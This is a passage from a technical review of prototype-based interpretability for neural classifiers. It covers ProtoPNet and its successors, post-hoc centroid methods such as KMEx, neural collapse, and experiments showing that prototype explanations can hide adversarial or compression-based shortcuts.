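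These sums complicate the explanation "it is a 6 because it is close to this 6". Together, the three 6-like prototypes lower the score of class 6 by 9.2, and the other twelve raise it by 33.6. Closeness matters because it avoids a penalty. If the nearest prototype had been at a distance of 1.4, it would have lowered the score of class 6 by another 14 points. But the network reaches its answer largely by elimination, and a user who saw only the closest prototype would miss most of the calculation. The pictures can also mislead users, since one prototype looks like a 2 but its negative weights for 7 and 8 are larger in magnitude than its weight for 2.

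The decoder limits this design to simple pictures. Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. This is probably because when an embedding leaves a detail undetermined, the picture with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possibilities. All the decoded cars had the same average colour, since colour doesn't help to identify the viewing angle, and the decoded clothes had lost their stripes and collars. A digit on a plain background has few such details to lose, but a photograph of a bird also contains leaves, light and fine feather texture, which averaging blurs.

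### Comparing parts of a photograph

Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The network has no decoder and represents each prototype by a piece of a training photograph. It compares parts of images instead of whole images, as a birdwatcher might point out a head or a wing bar.

The encoder consists of the layers of a standard image network and two small additional ones. From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it produces a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. These 49 patch embeddings take the place of the single embedding used so far. Each species has ten part prototypes, so there are 2,000 in all, and each has the same length as a patch embedding. The network scores a photograph as follows:

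1. For each prototype, it calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 patch embeddings.
2. It converts each distance to a similarity with the function that PB&J also uses, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max pooling.
4. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 resulting similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

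With ε small enough to ignore, the similarity takes these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

Distant patches contribute almost nothing. Among close ones, each tenfold reduction in d² adds about 2.3 to the similarity, so a single very close match can outweigh dozens of weak ones. Enlarging the grid of 49 similarities to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of where the match is, which a user can view beside the prototype.

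### Training ProtoPNet

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, with

loss = classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of its own class, averaged over the images. It resembles R₂, but only one patch has to be close, so patches of sky and branches need not be near any prototype. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the corresponding average for prototypes of other classes, so minimizing it increases the distance to the nearest wrong prototype. If a sparrow prototype represented something that many species share, it would closely match patches from images of other species, and training would push it away from them.

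Repulsion of this kind drove LVQ2.1's prototypes away from the data. In ProtoPNet, a sigmoid in the encoder's final layer keeps every number in a patch embedding between 0 and 1, so the embeddings cannot drift without limit. But ProtoPNet's loss has no term like R₁, which pulls every prototype towards a real example.

During this stage, the last layer's weights are fixed at 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. Chen and colleagues intended the negative weights to discourage resemblance to the prototypes of wrong classes, but weights of 1.5 and 0 would give identical probabilities. If S is the sum of the similarities to one class's prototypes and T is the sum over all classes, the score for that class is S − 0.5(T − S), which equals 1.5S − 0.5T. The 0.5T term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax.

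The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest patch embedding from any training image of its class. R₁ only pulled prototypes gradually toward training examples, whereas projection makes the match exact. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its heat map to the size of that training image and cut out the smallest rectangle of the image that contains the top 5% of values.

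The third stage adjusts only the last layer. Its loss is the classification loss plus a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own. This penalty tends to bring many of those weights to zero or close to it. Chen and colleagues want them near zero to avoid explanations of the form "this bird is species A because it is not species B". The earlier network got much of its score for the handwritten 6 in this way. Because the encoder and prototypes are fixed, the problem is convex, so the optimisation can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

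### The woodpecker's score

Chen and colleagues follow one test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through the network. Its best match to a prototype showing another red-bellied woodpecker's head has a similarity of 6.499, and its best match to a wing prototype of the same species has a similarity of 4.392. Ignoring ε, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. If both weights are 1, the two matches add 10.891 to the species' score. The species' other prototypes add their own similarities. The network scores the other 199 species in the same way, and the red-bellied woodpecker gets the highest score.

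The built-in view is most persuasive here. The score is a sum, so removing the head prototype would lower the species' score by exactly 6.499. The user can also see how much a feature favours one species over another. For a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 3.954 to the head of its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training uses only the names of the species, so nobody has to label heads or wings. People supply those words when they look at the pictures, and the encoder may not respond to the same features as they do. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes.

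### How much the projection theorem guarantees

Projection moves the prototypes after the encoder has adapted to them, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the effect. Take one correctly classified image. For each prototype, let r be the distance it moves during projection, and let d be the distance from its old position to the image's nearest patch embedding. For some number δ between 0 and 1, the theorem assumes that:

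- each prototype's nearest patch in the image is the same before and after projection;
- for prototypes of the correct class, r ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)·d and d ≤ √(1−δ);
- for all other prototypes, r ≤ θd − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ);
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

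Δ = m · log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and no other score rises by more than Δ. If the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

Chen and colleagues describe this as protecting images that the network classified "with some confidence". The required confidence depends on the product (1+δ)(2−δ), which equals 2 + δ − δ² and is greater than 2 for every permitted δ. With ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is therefore always more than 20 · log 2, or about 13.9, and at δ = 0.5 it reaches 16.2. A gap of 13.9 means that the second class gets about a millionth of the winner's probability. Scores that add up ten similarities can differ by that much, but the theorem doesn't cover the closer decisions that a user is most likely to question.

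The required gap stays above 13.9 even when the prototypes hardly move, which suggests that the bound is loose. A direct calculation gives a tighter one. If each prototype moves by at most 5% of d, its distance to the image's nearest patch changes by at most 5%, even if a different patch becomes the nearest, and its similarity changes by at most about 0.10. Ten prototypes per class can therefore narrow the gap between two classes by at most about 2.0.

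The condition on movement is harder to avoid. For the correct class, r can never exceed 0.41d, whatever the value of δ. Projection moves the prototype to the nearest training patch, so the image's own best patch must have been at least 2.4 times as far from the prototype as that training patch was. The theorem therefore doesn't cover images that matched a prototype about as well as the best training example did, which are the strongest matches. Keeping the movements small still helps, and the cluster cost encourages this, but developers have to measure accuracy after projection instead of relying on the proof.

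### Later designs

With 2,000 prototypes, a user cannot easily survey the whole model, and many features occur in more than one species. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, a network that lets classes share prototypes and needs only 202 for the 200 bird species. Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool. Training gradually concentrates each distribution on a single prototype, and a penalty discourages a class from choosing the same prototype twice. ProtoPool scores a prototype by its maximum similarity to the image minus its average similarity across the image. In one example, a prototype with a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. A prototype that matches every part of a picture equally well, as a patch of background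 might, would score close to zero. Rymarczyk and colleagues criticise an earlier sharing design, ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, because it can explain a prediction entirely by features the image lacks. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is true of many other species.

Sharing prototypes between classes makes some explanations harder to follow. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows ProtoPool matching the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow, with no indication of what the two have in common. The paper's own method, ProtoConcepts, represents a prototype as a ball in the embedding space instead of a point. Every patch embedding inside the ball gets the same similarity, so any training patch in it can illustrate the prototype equally well and projection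 is unnecessary. To fill the balls with examples, the cluster cost covers several prototypes per image instead of only the nearest. A penalty on the radius keeps the balls small, and the method removes any that end up empty. In one test, lowering the initial radius from 4.5 to 4.0 reduced the number of usable prototypes from 188 to 61, and the accuracy after removing the empty ones from 85.2% to 81.5%.

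Showing several image patches for a prototype can correct a wrong guess about what it represents. From a single ProtoPNet patch, the red throat of a male hummingbird appeared to be the important feature. The corresponding ProtoConcepts patches also included grey throats, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the prototype represented something broader, the grey head and its transition to the body. They also ran an online survey with ten test images, in which participants saw the explanations for the two most probable classes and had to say which one the model had predicted. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts. With ProtoPNet they were right 51.5% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Ten images is a small sample, but the ProtoPNet result is a problem for the built-in view, because participants could not identify the prediction even when shown the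 prototypes that had determined it.

Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) use a decoder again in *ProtoGMVAE*. They object that the patch chosen by projection may not show what mattered for the classification, and that projection lowers accuracy and interrupts training. Their encoder produces a Gaussian distribution for each image instead of a single point, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training pulls these distributions towards a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, between 20 and 150 in their experiments. The centre of each Gaussian in the mixture is a prototype that the decoder can turn into an image. Prototypes are not assigned to classes in advance.

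To test how well the prototypes cover varied classes, Blanchard and colleagues relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even and made some digits much rarer than others. ProtoGMVAE's 20 prototypes included every digit, while those of ProtoVAE, an earlier design with a fixed set of prototypes for each class, were mostly unrecognisable shapes. ProtoGMVAE was slightly less accurate than ProtoVAE on all four standard datasets, by 0.3 points on MNIST and 2.6 on CIFAR-10. All four contain only small images, so drawing convincing prototypes for detailed photographs remains difficult.

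ProtoGMVAE also lacks part of what made the woodpecker example persuasive, because no step in its prediction measures how close the image lies to a prototype. Instead, one branch of the network outputs a probability for each Gaussian directly, and a linear layer turns these probabilities into class scores. Blanchard and colleagues chose this design because similar-looking images can belong to different classes, which makes it hard to use one space for both reconstruction and classification. Training encourages the probabilities to agree with the positions of the Gaussians but does not guarantee it. A user shown the decoded centre of the most probable Gaussian may therefore be looking at something the network never compared with the image.

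## The case for computing centroids after training

To get explanations from ProtoPNet or any of its successors, a developer has to train a new network. People who favor computing centroids after training object, first, that this training is awkward. ProtoPNet needs three stages and several extra loss terms, whose weights someone has to choose. FLINT, another self-explaining network, has six weighted terms. Its developers found that using all of them from the start can lead to a poor solution, so they switch between combinations during training. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* argues that such complications keep people from using these models.

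The more serious objection is that the new network differs from the one people already use. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that prototype networks differ from the classifiers they are meant to explain or replace, so findings about one may not apply to the other. If a hospital already reads scans with an ordinary network, a ProtoPNet trained on the same scans would have prototypes that explain ProtoPNet's decisions, but perhaps not those of the hospital's network. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, made a similar point about networks like the one Li and colleagues built. These networks cannot explain an existing classifier, so a user has to adopt them as the classifier and accept any loss of accuracy.

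### Clustering the embeddings of a finished network

KMEx starts from a network that someone has already trained. In more detail than before, the procedure is:

1. Keep the encoder fixed and compute the embedding of every training image.
2. Take one class at a time and run k-means on its embeddings. K-means starts with a chosen number of points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle.
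3. Discard the softmax head. Assign each new image to the class of the nearest resulting centroid.
4. To show a centroid to a user, display the training image whose embedding is closest to it.

The embeddings are fixed once training ends, so most of the difficulties of learning centroids during training disappear. The averages cannot go out of date, and no loss pulls the classes together. K-means also lets one cluster hold more images than another, whereas Deep Nearest Centroids divides each class equally. The only new setting is the number of centroids per class, and a developer can change it without retraining the encoder. K-means easily handles embeddings as short as ResNet34's. Boubekki and Clemmensen say the main limitation of this approach is very large datasets, though their preliminary results suggest that clustering a subset of the data works about as well.

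*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* describes KMEx as "not a post-hoc explainability method per se" because it produces a new classifier. Similar accuracy doesn't show how often this classifier agrees with the original network. On photographs of 200 bird species, Boubekki and Clemmensen measured accuracies of 79.1% for the original network and 78.6% for KMEx with several centroids per class. Given only those figures, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 42.3% of the photographs.

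### Weight vectors as prototypes

Boubekki and Clemmensen also prove that an ordinary convolutional classifier already has the form of a prototype network. Its encoder first produces a grid of patch vectors h₁ to h_R, much like the 7 by 7 grid in ProtoPNet. An averaging step turns the grid into a single embedding z, and the softmax head scores each class by z·w, leaving out the bias. The dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so

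z·w = (1/R) Σ_r (h_r·w)

Suppose two patches are (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the weight vector is (2, 1). The patches score 5 and 7, which average 6, and their mean (2, 2) also scores 6. We can therefore describe the network as comparing every patch with each class's weight vector and averaging the scores. ProtoPNet does something similar with distances, but it keeps the best match for each prototype instead of the average.

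The algebra is correct, but it is little evidence that the weight vectors explain anything. It holds for any weight vectors the network compares with its inputs, even if they don't resemble any input. The dot product is also an odd measure of resemblance, because a patch vector twice as long as w, in the same direction, scores twice as high as w itself.

Boubekki and Clemmensen agree that weight vectors make poor prototypes. Each class has only one, and when they tried several and pooled the scores, a single direction came to dominate each class. Training also only requires the embeddings of a class to fall on the correct side of the boundaries, so they can still lie far from the weight vector.

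To measure this, Boubekki and Clemmensen used the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They took a ResNet34 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on MNIST, on STL-10, which has photographs in ten classes, and on the CUB-200 bird photographs. They then averaged the cosines between each kind of prototype and the embeddings of its own class and of other classes:

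| Prototype | Embeddings | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | own class | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Weight vector | other classes | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| One k-means centroid | own class | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| One k-means centroid | other classes | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet prototype | own class | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ProtoPNet prototype | other classes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

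On the bird photographs, a cosine of 0.51 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees between a weight vector and a typical embedding of its class, compared with about 22 degrees for the centroid's cosine of 0.93. But the centroid was almost certain to have the higher cosine. With one cluster per class, k-means returns the class mean, and if all embeddings have the same length, no direction has a higher average cosine with them than their mean.

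A vector can have a high cosine with its own class and still be a poor prototype. ProtoPNet's prototypes point in nearly the same direction as the embeddings of every class, so you can tell almost nothing about a prototype's class from its direction. Measured by the difference between cosine with their own class and cosine with other classes, the weight vectors separate the bird species slightly better than the centroids do (0.51 against 0.46). The weight vectors leave out what all the birds have in common, which the centroids keep.

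### Neural collapse

The low cosines are surprising next to an earlier finding that weight vectors and class means come to line up. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks had classified practically all the training images correctly. During this late phase, four things happened gradually, which they named neural collapse:

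- The embeddings of each class contracted towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean of all embeddings, became equally long and spread out as far as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two approached −1/(C − 1), so three classes would form an equilateral triangle.
- Each weight vector became proportional to its class mean, again measured from the overall mean.
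- The network's decisions approached those of the nearest-centroid rule.

In this kind of collapse, each class shrinks to a point but the points stay far apart, unlike the collapse that makes a classifier useless, where the classes merge.

The last change follows from the two before it. Let m be the overall mean and c the mean of some class. If the class's weight vector is a positive multiple of c − m, then with suitable biases its score rises and falls with (c − m)·(z − m). Because the centred means have equal lengths, this product is the only part that differs between classes when we multiply out the squared distance to each class mean, as for the distance head. A larger product means a smaller distance, so the class with the highest score has the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two changes, once complete, bring about the other two if the head is the best one for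 those embeddings. They also found that the proportion of test images on which the head and the nearest-centroid rule disagreed fell towards zero as training continued.

Neural collapse is the best theoretical support for computing centroids after training. If it happens, an ordinary softmax head becomes a distance head without being designed as one, and centroids computed afterwards describe its decisions correctly. But complete collapse would also remove most of what the centroids could explain. All the training images of a class would have the same embedding, whether they showed birds in flight or on a branch. Sub-centroids would have nothing to separate, and the nearest prototype would give a user no information beyond the predicted class.

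### Why the measured cosines are lower

Neural collapse concerns class means measured from the overall mean. If two classes have means (10, 1) and (10, −1), the overall mean is (10, 0) and the centred means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Weight vectors of (0, 1) and (0, −1) would align perfectly with the centred means, but the cosine between (0, 1) and the uncentred mean (10, 1) is only 0.10.

Boubekki and Clemmensen's figures indicate that they did not centre the embeddings. If they had, a centroid's average cosine with other classes would have been slightly negative, not 0.32 to 0.47. We can estimate from their table what neural collapse would predict without centring. Assume that all embeddings have the same length and that the class means are equally far apart. If a centroid has an average cosine of a with its own class and b with other classes, then a weight vector that lines up exactly with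 the centred class mean has an average cosine with its own class of

√((1 − 1/C) · a(a − b))

For the bird photographs, with a = 0.93, b = 0.47 and C = 200, this gives a cosine of 0.65 with the class itself. The estimates are 0.67 for MNIST and 0.51 for STL-10. The measured values were lower, at 0.51, 0.48 and 0.46 in the same order. For other classes, the same assumptions predict 0.00, −0.07 and −0.06, close to the measured 0.00, −0.05 and −0.04. Centring therefore accounts for the cosines with other classes and for a good part, but not all, of the low cosines with the class itself. On these assumptions, the weight vectors would be about 39, 44 and 26 degrees from the centred class means.

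Incomplete neural collapse could explain the rest. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, beginning before the late phase of training and increasing during it. Boubekki and Clemmensen followed the training set-up used for KMEx, which ran for 10 epochs on MNIST and 30 on STL-10, while Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 epochs on both. The cosine similarities between the centroids and their own classes, which ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, also show that the embeddings of each class had not collapsed to a single point.

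However, the pattern across datasets doesn't fit this explanation well. The STL-10 network was the furthest from fitting its training data, with 95.6% of training images classified correctly against 100% for the other two, yet its weight vectors came closest to the prediction. Another possible cause is the head's random initial values. Gradient descent changes a weight vector very little in directions where the embeddings hardly vary, so the vector stays close to its initial value in those directions. This effect might be stronger on an easy task such as MNIST, where the loss soon becomes small. Tracking the angle between each weight vector and its centred class mean during training would test this.

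A developer might train for longer so that the head and the centroids agree. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, test accuracy rose a little during the late phase of training in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse results on test data. For one ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the embeddings of the test images did not collapse at all. Users want explanations for new images, whose embeddings may remain scattered even when those of the training images cluster tightly.

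### Centroid rules without collapse

More recent work suggests that centroids can classify well even when the classes are far from collapsed. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested 36 pretrained networks for images, sound and text without changing them. They computed the mean embedding of each class, rescaled it to length 1, and assigned each input to the class whose mean gave the largest dot product. With DINOv3 7B, a large image network, this rule reached 85.5% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, although the typical distance of an embedding from its class mean was about 1.5 times the length of the mean.

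Avidan and colleagues investigated why so much spread does so little harm by randomly rotating the embeddings of each class around their mean. The rotation preserved the size of the spread and the positions of the means but changed the spread's direction. Accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors had come from the part of the spread that lay along the directions of the class means. A space with thousands of dimensions has many other directions in which embeddings can vary without affecting the classification.

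Each class also had only a few main rivals. On average, a single rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's images, and about 14 rivals accounted for 90% of them. For leopards, the main rivals included snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. An explanation of this classifier could therefore compare an image with just a handful of the thousand centroids.

These results concern the accuracy of a centroid rule, and many of the networks had no classification head to explain. Avidan and colleagues report that the rule closely tracks trained linear heads, but it can explain a head's prediction for a particular image only if the two agree on that image. In the language models that predict the next word, the rule worked best one to three layers before the last, whereas these models make their own predictions from the last layer.

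Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, derive a centroid rule from the training itself, for a much narrower case. They replaced most of the pixels in each training image with random values and left the labels correct. They prove that, for extremely wide, fully connected networks trained with a squared-error loss, the class scores reduce to random background and a measure of how closely the test image matches the average clean image of the class, after subtracting the average of all classes, as the corruption approaches 100%. Roughly, no single training image contains enough information to be useful, so the network can use only the class averages.

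They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on handwritten characters and small clothing images. When noise replaced 80% of the pixels in the training images, accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 70% or more. At around 90% replacement, it matched the centroid rule's accuracy. The centroids here are averages of raw images, so a user can look at them directly, without an opaque encoder in between. But people rarely train on images that noisy. When trained on clean images, the same networks do considerably better than the centroid rule, so they must be using something other than that rule.

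### Imitating a language model

Computing centroids requires access to the embeddings. When a model's owner doesn't provide them, one can still record the model's predictions and train a second model to reproduce them. Guidotti and colleagues do this for one image at a time. Their method generates variations of the image, labels them with the original classifier, and fits a decision tree to the labels. It then shows the user generated images that the tree places in the same class as the original and others just across the boundary.

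Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a prototype network to imitate a large language model that sorts texts into categories. Their method, ProtoSurE, works as follows:

1. The language model labels a set of texts. ProtoSurE learns from these labels and doesn't need the true ones.
2. ProtoSurE splits each text into sentences, and a separate, smaller encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. Scores that estimate which words influenced the language model determine how much each word counts.
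3. It computes the cosine between each sentence and a set of prototypes. The prototypes start as k-means centroids of sentence embeddings and then change during training. Each one is shown to users as the training sentence closest to it.
4. A linear layer multiplies the cosines by weights, and the results for all the sentences add up to a score for each category.

The training loss combines a classification loss, a term that draws each prototype towards some training sentence, and a term that discourages prototypes from overlapping. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a hotel review has three sentences, which praise a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. They match prototypes for cleanliness, service and food with cosine similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.75. Multiplying these by the prototypes' weights of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 gives contributions of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.45. The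 positive score is therefore 2.02, while the negative score is 0.45.

Anyone can check this sum, but ProtoSurE computed it, and the language model never compared the review with those prototypes. Wei and colleagues argue that the explanation is still faithful, because ProtoSurE gives the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time on average. For three of the models, agreement ranged from 70.2% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the task.

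Agreement is weak evidence on easy tasks, where any two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. ProtoSurE reached 96.5% agreement on hotel reviews after only 128 examples, which suggests that many methods could have matched the language model on that task. For one model, average agreement fell from 91.9% to 91.1% without the word scores, which are the only information from inside the language model. So ProtoSurE can reproduce most of the answers with almost no information about how the language model produced them.

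Researchers can still use an imitation to choose experiments on the original. Wei and colleagues removed the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and gave the shortened text back to the language model. Its answer changed in 18.6% of cases on average, more often than when they used any of four established methods to pick the sentence. This is direct evidence that those sentences influenced the language model, but it doesn't show why, so the prototype for cleanliness is still only a guess at the reason.

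### A reply from the built-in view

Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies fully to ProtoSurE. Its answers agree with the language model's 89.6% of the time, so about one in ten of its explanations is for an answer the language model didn't give. Even when the answers match, the explanation may not reflect how the language model reached its answer.

KMEx is harder to dismiss because it keeps the original encoder and changes only the last step. Someone who wants explanations built into the classifier can accept KMEx as a classifier, since its centroids determine its decisions. But it is then a different classifier from the original, so the complaint about explaining a different network applies to it too. A hospital that keeps its softmax head but shows doctors the nearest centroids is using one classifier to decide and another to explain. Complete neural collapse would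 remove this difference, but the measured cosines suggest that collapse is often incomplete.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the encoder should learn together with the prototypes. K-means can only group what the encoder has kept, and training with a softmax head does little to make the encoder keep differences within a class or give recognisable parts of an object their own patches. When the developers of KMEx clustered patches of the bird photographs instead of whole images, accuracy fell by about eight points and some prototypes showed background. They took the background prototypes as a sign that the network had learned to use the background. It may have, but k-means forms a cluster wherever there are many similar patches, whether or not they affect the decision. ProtoPNet uses a separation cost to prevent this.

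Boubekki and Clemmensen clustered patch vectors that combined the outputs of the encoder's last three blocks of layers, then classified each image by a vote among its patches. This gave more detailed maps of the image, but accuracy on the birds fell to 52.8%, compared with 75.2% when they used only the last block. The earlier layers evidently separate patches by species much less well, and clustering can't change that. Only further training could, but it would produce a different network from the one already in use.

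## The case that a latent distance is not yet an explanation

Joint training and k-means produce different centroids, but in both cases the encoder determines which inputs lie close to them. Sceptics can accept that ProtoPNet's similarities determine its scores, and that the woodpecker's head matched a prototype with a similarity of 6.499. Their objection is that a user can check how the similarities add up to a score, but can't check the 6.499 itself, because it comes from the opaque part of the network. The user sees two photographs of heads side by side and supplies a reason for the match, perhaps the red crown. The encoder may have placed the two patches close together because of something else, and the explanation would look the same.

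An explanation of this kind can be faithful and still mislead the reader. Sceptics therefore ask what people conclude from the pictures, as well as whether the network used them.

### Similarity for the network and for a person

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) starts from how people explain things to one another. Someone can justify calling a bird a woodpecker by pointing out that its head resembles another woodpecker's, but this works only if the listener finds the heads alike for the same reasons. If the network measures similarity by different features from those the user relies on, the user would have to understand the embeddings, which nobody can read. The paper concludes that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person.

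This condition is demanding because a single counterexample refutes it. But a user mainly needs agreement on the kinds of images the network will be used on, so it matters how easily the condition fails and on which images.

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for patches that the network treats as similar but a person doesn't. They trained ProtoPNets with three different encoders on the 200 bird species. They then took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype with a sensible match, such as a head matched to a head. They used gradient descent on the pixels to search for a change that would lower the prototype's similarity at the original place and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network still named the right species after the change, but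 it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the head.

They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each, and counted a photograph as a success if they could move at least one of the five. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, since a rate of 99.5% is possible even if only about one in five attempts to move a prototype worked.

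A defender of the built-in view can reply that these failures require deliberately crafted noise. Neural networks are generally vulnerable to such noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues admit that the result is not very surprising. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images. It reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Few developers would give up about 20 points of accuracy for steadier explanations, and Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether people found the steadier ones easier to understand.

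### A cue that the pictures do not show

The second experiment needs no adversary. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone. Something similar could happen by accident if a developer collects images from several sources. They tested the trained networks twice, first with the same 100 species compressed and then with no compression at all:

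| Encoder | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the species with compressed training images. Those species make up about half of the test set, which means accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression as a sign of the species. This cue helped them in the first test, where all three did better than the same designs trained on normal photographs.

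The explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed test image, the network displayed bird parts next to similar bird parts, and the matches looked sensible. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest, although the photographs looked the same to a person. This result damages the built-in view more than the crafted noise does, because the mistake is realistic and a user who studied the prototypes would have missed the most important fact about the network.

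To remedy this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, so that compression was no longer correlated with species. Accuracy was then between 74.6% and 77.7% on both test sets, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely. But a developer has to know about the cue before removing it, and the prototypes wouldn't have revealed it.

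Prototypes can expose cues that occupy a visible part of the image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part prototypes, gives an example from skin-cancer screening. In the training data, coloured patches appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. PIP-Net, a part-prototype network, learned to use them, and one of its prototypes showed such a patch, where a doctor could notice it. Watermarks are a less clear case. *This looks more like that* (2021) describes a ProtoPNet trained on images with a text watermark. Its heat map covered both the text and the grass around it, so a user couldn't tell which had mattered. Compression affects the whole image, so no patch would isolate it.

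### Colour, shape or texture

A prototype can show a real part of a bird without showing which property of that part matters. A patch with a pelican's beak might stand for an orange colour or a long shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) propose measuring which property matters and printing the result beside the prototype, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

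Their method alters one property of an image at a time. It reduces the contrast or the saturation, shifts the hue, distorts shapes by displacing the pixels along a wave, or smooths away texture. Let g be the similarity between a prototype and its best-matching patch, and let ĝ be the similarity at the same place after the alteration. The importance of the property for that image is g − ĝ. To describe the prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all the training images k, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well:

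importance = Σ_k g_k (g_k − ĝ_k) / Σ_k g_k

The weights keep irrelevant images from diluting the result. If changing the hue lowers the similarity from 4 to 3 in an image that contains the feature, and leaves it at 0.5 in one that doesn't, a plain average gives an importance of 0.5, while the weighted average gives 4/4.5, or 0.89. Nauta and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the five alterations so that each one moved the embeddings by the same average distance. Otherwise, a property could appear important just because they had altered it more.

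They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. Saturation and contrast had moderate effects throughout, while hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and little for others. For two prototypes, the obvious reading of the picture was wrong. One showed red webbed feet, and a person might assume it stood for the webbing, but the scores indicated that the colour mattered more, and the best matches from other species had red feet without webs. The other showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the prototype also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

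One of the paper's checks doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The paper reports that the scores hold for new images because the averages for training and test images do not differ significantly, but it cites p-values far below 0.001. Values that small from a test of this kind would normally mean that the averages do differ. The method also covers only the properties that someone thought to include, so it would cover compression only if a developer suspected it and added it as a sixth alteration.

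Nauta and colleagues did not test the scores on people, reasoning that people cannot know which properties the network uses and so can't confirm the scores. That is true, but an experiment could still measure whether seeing the scores helps people predict which patches the network will match. Without such a test, the scores are evidence about the network, but we don't know whether they help anyone understand it better.

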